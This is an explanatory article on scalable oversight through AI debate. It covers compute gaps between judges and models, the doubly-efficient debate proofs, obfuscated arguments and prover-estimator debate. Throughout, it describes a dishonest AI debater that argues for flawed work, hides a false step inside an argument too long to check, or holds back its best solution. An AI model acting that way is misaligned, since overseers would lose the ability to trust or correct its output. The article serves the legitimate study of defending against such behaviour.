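# Overseeing an AI system that has far more compute than its overseers

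## Who oversees whom, and what having less compute means

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Much of the training of today's language models relies on human judgement. A person, or a model that imitates one, compares answers and marks the better one. When the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, these marks can reward work that only looks right. Researchers have therefore proposed giving the person a second AI to find faults in the first one's work. One of the best-known proposals is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

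The judge is the limited human, or weaker AI, that decides whether to accept a claim. The system being checked has produced some work and may be trying to get it accepted whether or not it is right. The judge may have a helper, an AI that looks for faults in the work and reports them truthfully. The judge and helper together are the honest side. Compute is the amount of calculation a party can do, and the honest side may have far less of it than the system it is checking.

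### A code change that nobody can read

Programmers propose changes to a shared program in a pull request, which somebody has to approve. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model submits a pull request too large and complex for an expert to review carefully. A second model acts as the code reviewer and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and says the library behaves differently. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs another version. A human can settle that last point in a minute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

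In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun and now works at Anthropic, describes having Anthropic's model Claude translate 535,496 lines of code into Rust over 11 days. The resulting pull request added more than a million lines, and at its peak the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner watched the process and read outputs by hand, but he left the line-by-line review to other copies of Claude, at least two for each copy that wrote code. Each reviewing copy saw only the changed lines and had instructions to assume they were wrong. The reviewers caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled cleanly. Sumner also relied on a test suite with a million assertions, which most projects do not have.

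The same pressure exists in more ordinary projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of pull requests with AI. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so that measure shows no sign of a drop in quality. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that one account opened 12 pull requests on his open-source project in under three hours, and observes that creating one now takes much less effort than reviewing it. Adding AI reviewers may not be enough by itself. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people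 at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up.

In these cases the problem is mostly volume. The theory of debate deals with a worse problem, where a model submits a flawed change and then argues for it as well as it can.

### Three gaps

The first gap is between the judge and the models. In the code example, the human judge can check one version number, while the two AIs can work through the whole change. The debate method assumes this gap exists and is meant to make it harmless.

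There can be a second gap, between the honest AI and the dishonest one, because the reviewing model might be smaller or older than the model it reviews, or have less compute for each question. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate needs agents of roughly equal strength, because a debater that is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They thought equality would be easy to arrange, since a developer can run the same trained network on both sides. But a developer who distrusts a new model has some reason not to use it as its own critic, and may prefer an older model with a longer record, which would make the two sides unequal again.

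The third gap is between outside evaluators and the system they test. Suppose the company that received the code change hires an auditor to judge whether the model should be submitting changes at all. The auditor has to predict the model's behaviour across many future tasks, perhaps with fewer machines and less time than the developer, and only partial access to the model. The auditor may also have no helper as strong as the model under test, and would then face the second gap too.

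A result about one of these gaps does not carry over to the others. For example, a proof that a slow judge can referee two equally powerful debaters addresses the first gap but not the second.

### Compute, capability and information

"Weaker" can refer to different kinds of compute. Training compute is the compute a developer uses once, to produce a model. Run-time compute is the compute used each time the model works on a question, for instance to reason for longer or to run many copies. Two copies of one model have the same training compute but can differ a thousandfold in run-time compute. In formal proofs, compute is a count of elementary steps, which is closer to run-time compute than to training compute.

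The two kinds of compute matter at different stages of debate. Irving and colleagues proposed holding debates during training and expected that the finished model could usually answer without one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes continuing the debate after training, but without a human in it. Users trust the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw, so they rely on the second model's run-time compute for protection.

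Capability is how well a system performs. More compute often raises it, but the two are measured differently. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures the gap between overseer and adversary in Elo ratings, the chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used benchmark leaderboards to choose Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and a range of lower-scoring models as judges. They report that the gap in capability between debater and judge was largest for human judges and small open models, and smallest for proprietary models. A benchmark score reflects many things at once, including persuasiveness, so this gap cannot be converted into a ratio of compute.

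Many debate experiments use an information gap, a difference in what the parties can see, as a stand-in for superior intelligence. The practice goes back to 2018, when most AI systems were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues wrote that they were replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They showed two debating programs a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge, a small image classifier. The debaters each named a digit and then took turns revealing a total of six pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with those pixels, compared with 59.4% with six random ones.

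The substitution is imperfect because a debater can close an information gap by showing the judge the right pixel or line of text, but there may be no single thing to show a judge who lacks a week of calculation. Having less information is also different from having less compute. Sumner's reviewers were the same model as the author, and they were deliberately given less information so that the author's reasoning would not sway them.

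### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Neither has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

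Debates can stay short because they follow one line of argument. The full case for a code change might be an enormous tree of points, objections and replies. A debater who disagrees attacks the weakest point, the other defends it, and they leave the rest undiscussed. If both debate well, the one path they take is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two strong Go players is better from a single game between them.

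Alice and Bob can narrow down a disagreement about a calculation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose they disagree about what the new function returns, and running it takes 1,024 steps. Both accept the contents of memory before step 1. Alice states the final result. Bob says it is wrong, so Alice must also state what memory held after step 512. If her final result is false, at least one half of her account must contain an error. Bob names the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat the procedure inside it. The judge could simply run a real program this short. The method is for calculations too long for the judge to run, or for steps that call for human judgement.

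Say that Alice slipped in one false step, number 700, and computed everything after it faithfully from the false value.

| Halving | Steps in dispute | Alice states memory after step | Her statement is | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | true | second half |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | false | first half |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | true | second half |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | false | first half |
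| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | true | second half |
| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | true | second half |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | true | second half |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | false | first half |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | true | second half |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | true | second half |

After ten halvings only step 700 is left. The judge carries out that step, gets a different result from Alice's, and rules for Bob. If Alice had been truthful throughout, the judge's result would have matched hers whichever halves Bob picked. A calculation of about a million steps needs only twenty halvings, so the judge's work grows very slowly with the length of the calculation. Bob's work grows much faster, because he must run the steps himself to choose correctly. In this example he runs 512 in the first round, 256 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,023.

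The method requires each step to have one definite result. If steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible even though the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

### What the 2018 theorem proves

A calculation takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The same machine would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Computer scientists use "polynomial" roughly to mean "feasible".

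An oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. In this field it usually stands for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave both the debaters and the judge access to this oracle in their 2023 paper. A debater uses it by predicting what a human would say, while the judge asks an actual human, which costs money.

Completeness is the guarantee that the judge accepts a true claim when an honest debater defends it. Soundness is the guarantee that the judge rejects a false claim when an honest debater opposes it, whatever the other side does. If chance plays a part, the guarantees are that the judge accepts true claims with a probability above one half and false ones with a probability below it, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates widens the difference. For the code change, completeness means that good code gets merged and soundness means that flawed code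 does not. A party is unbounded if it may use any amount of computation. A guarantee against an unbounded liar is very strong because it holds however large the compute gap is, but a guarantee that needs an unbounded honest debater is much less useful because no real debater has unlimited computation.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a judge that runs in polynomial time and asked which questions debate could settle. With no debaters, the judge can answer only what it can work out alone. With one AI proposing solutions, it can handle any problem whose solutions it can check, the class known as NP. Each further turn of argument extends the range of problems it can handle. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, debate reaches all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class includes perfect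 play at Go with a limit on turns. Repeated halving gives an idea of why debate reaches so far. Debaters can narrow a dispute over a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step in 100 halvings, and the judge can follow those if each state of memory is small enough to read.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), allows an even larger gap between judge and models. It shows that for essentially the same class of problems, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. If a circuit of about a million logic gates computes the answer, 23 bits are enough. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

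Both theorems assume an idealised judge. The 2018 proof uses a judge chosen to suit each problem and assumes that it never errs. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges. The assumption about the debaters is more serious here, because both theorems give them unbounded compute. In the 100-halvings case, an honest Bob would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to know which half to pick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the pull-request example, call the assumption of unbounded debaters too strong.

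The small example shows how the method fails without it. Give Bob a budget of 127 steps, about an eighth of the calculation, and suppose that he can check a state only by running the steps that lead to it. The first three choices take 512, 256 and 128 steps, which are all beyond his budget, so he guesses. If Alice has put her false step in a random place, he has a one in eight chance of guessing right all three times. If he does, the dispute is down to 128 steps and his budget is just enough to settle it. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and accepts a false result. This happens even though the judge makes no mistake and Bob is honest, because the calculation is too long for Bob to check. The more compute Alice has, the longer the calculations she can put forward. Later work on doubly-efficient debate and on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly find, examines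 what happens when the honest debater is the weaker one.

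## Proofs that an honest debater can win against unlimited compute

Bob lost the dispute over the 1,024-step calculation because he could run only 127 steps. If he had been able to run 1,023, he would have won, and extra compute would not have helped Alice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) proves more generally that an honest debater who can run roughly as many steps as the disputed calculation takes can beat an opponent with unlimited compute.

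### Three budgets and an unlimited opponent

Let T be the number of steps that the disputed calculation takes when nobody has to convince anyone of the result. A debate protocol is a set of rules for two debaters and a judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe each protocol by three budgets:

- Debater time is the number of steps that an honest debater needs.
- Judge time is the number of steps that the judge needs, including reading.
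- Judge queries are the questions that the judge puts to the oracle, which in practice means asking a person.

Alice always argues that the answer is yes and Bob that it is no, so which of them is honest depends on the correct answer. Completeness requires the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c, and soundness requires the judge to accept a false claim with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it.

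Both guarantees must hold against an opponent with any amount of compute, because the debater budget limits only the honest side. A protocol that meets this definition therefore works however much more compute the dishonest AI has, as long as the honest AI has enough to carry out its own part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a protocol doubly-efficient when the honest AI needs only polynomial compute and the judge does much less work than that.

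Computer scientists already had methods for checking one powerful machine without any opponent. The best-known theorems behind them, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem, are false when the calculation can consult a black box. The methods rewrite each step of a calculation as algebra, and a black box such as human judgement has no visible steps to rewrite. Debate avoids this difficulty because the second debater can simply point at a wrong answer and the judge can put the question to a person. (*How to Avoid Debate* returns to a single machine for some restricted kinds of calculation.)

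### Checking one line

The simplest doubly-efficient protocol uses cross-examination, an idea from research at OpenAI in late 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Cross-examination lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers. With language models, the overseer can easily do this by running a second copy or deleting the earlier messages from the first one's context. Cross-examination also lets the judge read selected parts of a debate instead of all of it.

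The protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the whole calculation, one line for each step, ending with the answer.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those lines and checks whether the disputed one follows from them. If it rests on a human judgement, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the line is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

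If Alice's answer is true and she writes the calculation out correctly, every line will pass, so Bob will have no error to point to. If her answer is false, at least one line does not follow from the lines before it, and Bob finds it by running the calculation himself. In the earlier example, only line 700 fails. Even if Alice had used a thousand years of computer time to choose where to put the false step, Bob would still find it in one pass through 1,024 lines.

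Theorem 5.3 in the paper shows that an honest debater needs O(T log T) time, meaning at most some fixed multiple of T log T. The judge needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of a question to the oracle, and makes O(1) queries, meaning at most some fixed number, which is one in this protocol. The factor log T, about 20 for a million steps, arises because a machine has to keep track of its place in the calculation. If the document in dispute is a legal contract, a person judges one clause, however long the contract is.

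Bob is still somewhat useful when his budget is too small. With 127 steps he can check 127 of the 1,024 lines, so he has about a one in eight chance of finding a single false line placed at random. He can also split the work among copies of himself, since checking a line requires only the lines it depends on. Eight copies can check 128 lines each and finish in an eighth of the time, although the total compute stays the same.

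The paper's Theorem 5.1 shows that with the halving method, an honest debater also needs O(T log T) time and the judge makes O(1) queries. The judge needs O(S log T) time, where S is the amount of memory the calculation uses, because the judge checks every memory state that Alice announces. For a calculation of about a billion steps that uses a million bits of memory, the judge has to go through about 30 states, or 30 million bits. With cross-examination and a question of 1,000 bits, the judge has to go through only about 30,000 bits. Both figures ignore constant factors. The advantage of halving is that Alice doesn't have to write out a billion lines, though both debaters still have to run the calculation.

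### When people would give different answers

So far the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question, but different people can give different answers. For example, some experts will say a medical trial has a serious flaw and others will say it doesn't. In Theorem 6.2, the paper's main result, a human judgement is the answer of a person picked at random, so each question has some probability of being answered yes. Developers make a similar assumption when they train language models on people's ratings.

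Uncertain answers create two problems. One is that tiny errors in the probabilities can add up over a long calculation. The theorem therefore applies only to calculations that tolerate small errors, and a number K measures how well they do so. A calculation is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probabilities of the oracle's answers by at most some amount ε, on every question at once, changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times ε:

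|P[final answer is yes, with the original oracle] − P[final answer is yes, with the shifted oracle]| < K · ε

If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point throughout moves the final probability by less than one point. If K is 50, the same shift could move it by almost 50 points and reverse the verdict.

The 2024 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrates this with a survey. Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The share of people who said yes will usually be off by about a percentage point. But any single error changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so that result would be wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it hardly makes sense to compute such a quantity from human answers, with or without debate. A result that depends on one uncertain judgement is not a problem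 by this measure, because K is then about 1. K is high when many small errors add up.

Irving and colleagues left the other problem open in 2018. If three-quarters of experts would call a trial flawed, either answer is plausible, and Alice could pick whichever suits her at every such step. The new protocol removes that choice by having the debaters do the following at each step that needs a judgement:

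1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the line reads "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. Bob either lets the step stand or objects to Alice's probability, which ends the debate.

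Suppose Alice states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.83 and 0.41. They add up to 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24, which is below 0.75, so the line is "yes". As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is random too, and neither debater can steer it. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the two differ by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the last line without asking anyone.

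Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary English: search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks and measured final exam results, and combine the results statistically. Alice carries out the plan and lists the evidence for each decision. She leaves out one study and states a probability of 0.75 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob disputes that probability. Human raters then judge the study, and the outcome of the whole debate depends on whether about three-quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

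The honest side no longer wins every time. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, assuming the calculation itself gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict is enough to reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1%.

### Twenty million judgements

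The theorem puts the number of judge queries at O(K²), which does not depend on T. For a fixed K this is a constant. How large a constant is another matter, and the protocol printed in the paper gives the answer. It sets an accuracy parameter d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect

r = 192 d² log 100

human judgements to settle an objection, where log is the natural logarithm. With K = 1, d is 150, d² is 22,500, and r comes to about 19.9 million. With K = 10 it is about 2 billion.

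The number is so large because the judge must compare Alice's probability with the raters' share to within 1/(4d), which is a sixth of a percentage point when K is 1. Alice can still misstate her probabilities by small amounts that Bob will not reliably catch. The protocol is strict enough to keep each error below 1/d, and the Lipschitz condition then keeps their combined effect on the final answer below K/d, or 1/150.

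Some of the twenty million comes from a loose inequality in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same accuracy with about 3.3 million judgements, which is still far more than anyone would pay for to settle one disputed study. Asking real people at every step of the calculation would take at most T judgements, so with the paper's constants, debate reduces the human work only if the calculation needs more than about twenty million judgements. A caffeine review with 500 studies and two judgements for each would need 1,000. A developer could use a few dozen raters and a wider tolerance, but the proof would not cover that debate.

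The result is more impressive for very long calculations, because the judge needs the same twenty million judgements whether the calculation takes a billion steps or a trillion. But K = 1 is a favourable case. The protocol requires a value for K in advance, and the paper offers no way to measure K for a plan written in English.

The compute that the honest debaters need grows in the same way, to O(K² T log T). Each debater estimates the probability at every step from 192 d² log(100T) simulated judgements. For a calculation of 1,000 steps with K = 1, that is about 50 million judgements per step, or 50 billion in all. A language model might be able to output a probability directly instead of sampling, but that probability would have to be as accurate as the sampled estimate.

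A computer has also checked a version of Theorem 6.2 written in the proof language Lean. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which documents the code, this version proves that the protocol gives correct verdicts, and it counts only oracle queries as time. Its slightly different definition of the Lipschitz condition makes the theorem slightly stronger, and its random numbers come from an outside source instead of the debaters. Its constants also differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. The figure of twenty million therefore applies to the protocol as printed, and the code is the better starting point for planning a real debate.

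One difference is only in how the same guarantee is stated. The Lean theorem gives soundness as 3/5, the probability of rejecting a false claim, while the paper gives it as 2/5, the probability of wrongly accepting one. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explained to a mathematician that the Lean figures are probabilities of success and need only exceed one half. When announcing the code, Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

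### Refuting a solution without being able to find one

In the caffeine example, the researcher supplied the plan, but people will more often want the AI to find the solution too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have Alice begin with a witness, which is a proposed solution together with any argument needed to check it. The debaters then dispute the checking under the same rules as before. A researcher could ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice would have to produce a plan, justify each part and carry it out. T is now the time it takes to check the witness, not including the time Alice took to find it.

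The computation required is essentially the same as without a witness, but it is divided unevenly between the two sides. Suppose Alice claims that 8,053 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The claim is false, because 8,053 is prime. If she offers 61 × 132, Bob multiplies them, gets 8,052 and wins, without needing to know that 8,053 is prime. One multiplication is enough to refute any pair she offers, even if the number has 600 digits and Alice has unlimited compute.

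Now suppose the number is 8,051, which is 83 × 97. An honest Alice who knows this wins easily. But the theorem assumes that she already has the witness, and allows no compute for finding it. The search is trivial for a four-digit number, but for a 600-digit number it may be far beyond her, even though she could check the answer almost instantly.

So a weaker honest AI can refute a false solution that it could never have found, but it cannot supply the true one. For example, a small reviewing model could show that a larger model's repair to a program does not work, without being able to write one that does. An overseer that distrusts its only strong model can still use that model's solutions, because the weaker model can check them. But the overseer cannot make the strong model offer its best solution. If Alice reports that she found nothing, Bob cannot show that she is holding something back.

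The same applies to a solution that is valid but poor. If the question is whether a delivery route shorter than 400 kilometres exists, Bob can reject a route of 410. If Alice offers one of 399, he cannot tell whether she knows of one of 300. She would need a separate argument to show that 399 is the shortest possible, and for many problems nobody knows a short argument of this kind. When such a debate fails, an overseer should conclude only that nobody has shown a solution, since one may still exist.

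### How little the judge has to read

A judge who rules on only one line of a T-line calculation still has to read which line it is, which takes about log T bits. The amount the judge reads therefore grows slightly with the length of the calculation, even when the number of human judgements does not. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) studies how much a judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

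The 23 bits for a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) gates come from a general bound of log₂(circuit size) + 3. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, one bit for the value Alice gave that gate, and two for the values of its inputs.

The number of bits the judge reads can't be reduced much. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about a thousand different positions. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge needs to read about 20. Letting the judge choose at random where to look would save at most about three bits.

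The paper's widest result covers essentially every problem that the 2018 version of debate could settle. In that version, the judge has to do a polynomial amount of checking at the end. Here, Alice does that checking instead and writes it out gate by gate, and Bob picks one gate for the judge to check. This reduces the judge's work from polynomial to logarithmic, but the debaters still have to play the original game, and the paper assumes they are all-powerful in order to do so.

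| Result | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Polynomial time |
| Halving (Theorem 5.1) | O(T log T) | Unbounded | O(S log T) time, O(1) human judgements |
| Cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) | O(T log T) | Unbounded | O(l log T) time, O(1) human judgements |
| Uncertain judgement (Theorem 6.2) | O(K² T log T) | Unbounded | O(K² + l log T) time, O(K²) human judgements |
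| *Debate is efficient with your time*, circuits | Unbounded | Unbounded | log(circuit size) + 3 bits |

In the million-gate example, the honest debater does not need unlimited compute, since anyone who can evaluate the circuit can play either role. Unlimited compute matters for the harder problems, where the debaters may face exponentially long calculations. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited compute, and what happens when the debate also depends on human judgement. A figure like 23 bits describes the gap between the judge and the debaters. For the harder problems, it does not show that an honest AI can beat a stronger opponent.

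### What the honest debater must be able to do

The 2023 protocols help a weaker honest AI only if it can run about T steps. An overseer can meet this condition by limiting the length of arguments. If Bob can check a billion steps, the rules can have the judge reject any longer argument, so that Bob can check everything Alice may submit, however strong she is. The judge will then also reject true claims that need a longer argument, so the overseer loses some useful answers because of the compute gap, but the gap does not lead the judge to accept false ones.

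The theorems also assume that both debaters can accurately predict what people would say on any question. In the version with uncertain answers, these predictions must be very accurate. With K = 1, Bob should object when his estimate differs from Alice's by a third of a percentage point. Suppose the true figure is 75%, Alice states it correctly, and Bob's model of human raters gives 76%. Bob objects, the raters side with Alice, and the judge accepts her conclusion even if she was planning to cheat at a later step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may give the debaters too much power, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

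This requirement can bring back the capability gap between the two AIs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper and later work, gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. In the post's example, an equally competent opponent of Moses works on the same draft. By the theorem, the opponent could have far less compute than Moses, but he would have to know how a lawyer would read each phrase, and a smaller or older model might not.

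Predicting human judgement perfectly does not correct its errors. If most people would get a question wrong, the protocol treats the wrong answer as the truth, and both debaters have to argue as if it were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this problem as future work in their conference slides, and warn that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

The theorems are also about strategies, not trained models. They show that an honest debater has a winning strategy within its compute budget, so rewarding a model for winning could train it to debate honestly. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a model that debates correctly might still have other aims.

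The most limiting condition on these results is that someone must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some of an AI's reasoning cannot take this form. It replies that human judgement is itself a kind of computation and that, on a widely held view in computer science, any computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a version in human-sized steps should exist. But that slowdown can be enormous. If the human version takes the cube of the number of steps, a calculation that takes the AI 10,000 steps becomes a trillion steps long. A model may also have learned a shortcut from its training data that it can justify only by going back through something as large as the data itself.

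In such cases T is too large for either debater, and the guarantee is useless in practice. Alice could instead write a short argument in large steps and expand only the step that Bob disputes, but this requires Bob to know which large step is wrong. If the argument is obfuscated, he cannot tell, and Alice may not know either.

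## Arguments too long to write out, and flaws nobody can find

A weaker honest debater that can work through the whole argument can beat an opponent with unlimited compute. Researchers had hoped that debate would also settle arguments too long for anybody to work through. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a serious obstacle. In the debates they ran between people, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

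### Nine true claims and a false one

Suppose Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob runs a primality test, a fast calculation that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and learns that she is wrong. One of the two factors must be smaller than the number's square root. Alice divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals, each about equally likely to contain that factor, and claims that none of them contains a factor.

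Nine of these claims are true. To pick out the false one, Bob would need to know roughly where the factor is, and there is no known fast way to find out on an ordinary computer, so he guesses. Alice divides the interval he chose into ten smaller ones and again says that all of them are empty, and he guesses again. If each claim splits into q parts and the debate lasts d rounds, Bob picks the false claim every time with probability 1/q^d. With ten intervals and six rounds, that is one in a million, and narrowing the interval to a single number would take about 300 rounds. In nearly every debate, the judge sees a true claim at the end and rules for Alice.

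Alice does not need more compute than Bob to do this, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes Bob has unlimited compute, which would let him find the factor.

Bob can argue in turn that the number fails the primality test and that the test is reliable. Alice can then reply that the proof of the test's reliability must contain an error, although she can't say where. Barnes and Christiano thought Bob could probably overcome this objection in this case by convincing the judge that the proof is much easier to check than the intervals. They were more worried about arguments that give the judge no such clue.

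In formal logic, Alice can build an obfuscated argument for any false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody can settle, for example that the 10⁴⁰th decimal digit of π is even. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. One of these steps must be false: the first if the digit is odd, or the second if it is even, because it then leads from a truth to a falsehood. Alice can defend each step in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which leaves one false step among four, then one among eight, and one among 1,024 after ten rounds.

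A judge would find it odd to hear about π in a debate on something else, so in ordinary language the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support nearly any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano managed this for all the physics problems they used, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

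Honest arguments on the same problems looked much like the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. When the debaters got down to single claims, the largest gap between their probabilities was 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of one claim to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

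They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw if there were one. That is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make it wrong. Later protocols have built on the second possibility.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator debate protocol in June 2025 and revised their paper in July 2026. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

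When a pull request puts everything into one giant function, a reviewer may be sure that it has bugs without being able to point to one. Such a reviewer loses under the older rules. The new rules let Bob, who is in the reviewer's position, give every claim about the function a fairly low probability. If Alice doesn't know where the bugs are either, she can't reliably show that any one of these probabilities is unreasonable.

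The debate opens with Alice's answer and Bob's probability that the claim is true. A random draw using Bob's probability comes out as true or false, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
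4. A random draw using these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance combines the marks into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. If Alice said "too low", she scores the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse. If she said "about right", she scores nothing.
6. She picks one sub-claim for the next round.

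A person judges the last remaining claim, and that judgement replaces the random result. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the human judgement counts most.

In the factoring example, Bob opens with a probability of 0 that the number is prime. Alice says it is prime, so she misses the opening reward she would have got for the honest answer. When she presents her ten intervals, Bob chooses probabilities under which exactly one interval contains the factor. He gives the first a 1 in 10 chance of containing it, the second a 1 in 9 chance if the first is empty, and so on. Every random draw then has exactly one false claim, so the combined result is always "not prime" and Alice cannot catch him contradicting himself.

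She then picks an interval, which Bob considers 90% likely to be empty. Suppose she says that 90% is too low and a person checks it. Nine times in ten the interval is empty and she gains 0.1. The other time it contains the factor and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she had said "too high". She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

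If Alice is the honest one, Bob could spread a large lie over many sub-claims so that each of his probabilities is only slightly off. The sensitivity ρ limits how thinly he can spread it. If ρ is 4 and Bob misstates the main claim by 40 percentage points, he must misstate some sub-claim by at least 10 points or contradict himself. Alice knows the right answers and picks the sub-claim where he is furthest off. His error can shrink by a factor of 4 in each round, so the protocol also multiplies the stakes by 4. The proof shows that Bob later loses at least ρ times what he gains from an opening lie.

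### The corrected definition of stability

The protocol works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability only slightly. The original definition considered an estimator whose probability for each sub-claim, given any outcome of the earlier ones, was off by less than ε. It required the conclusion's probability to change by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so the error in the conclusion had to be smaller than the error allowed in each sub-claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each sub-claim should lead to 95% confidence in the conclusion.

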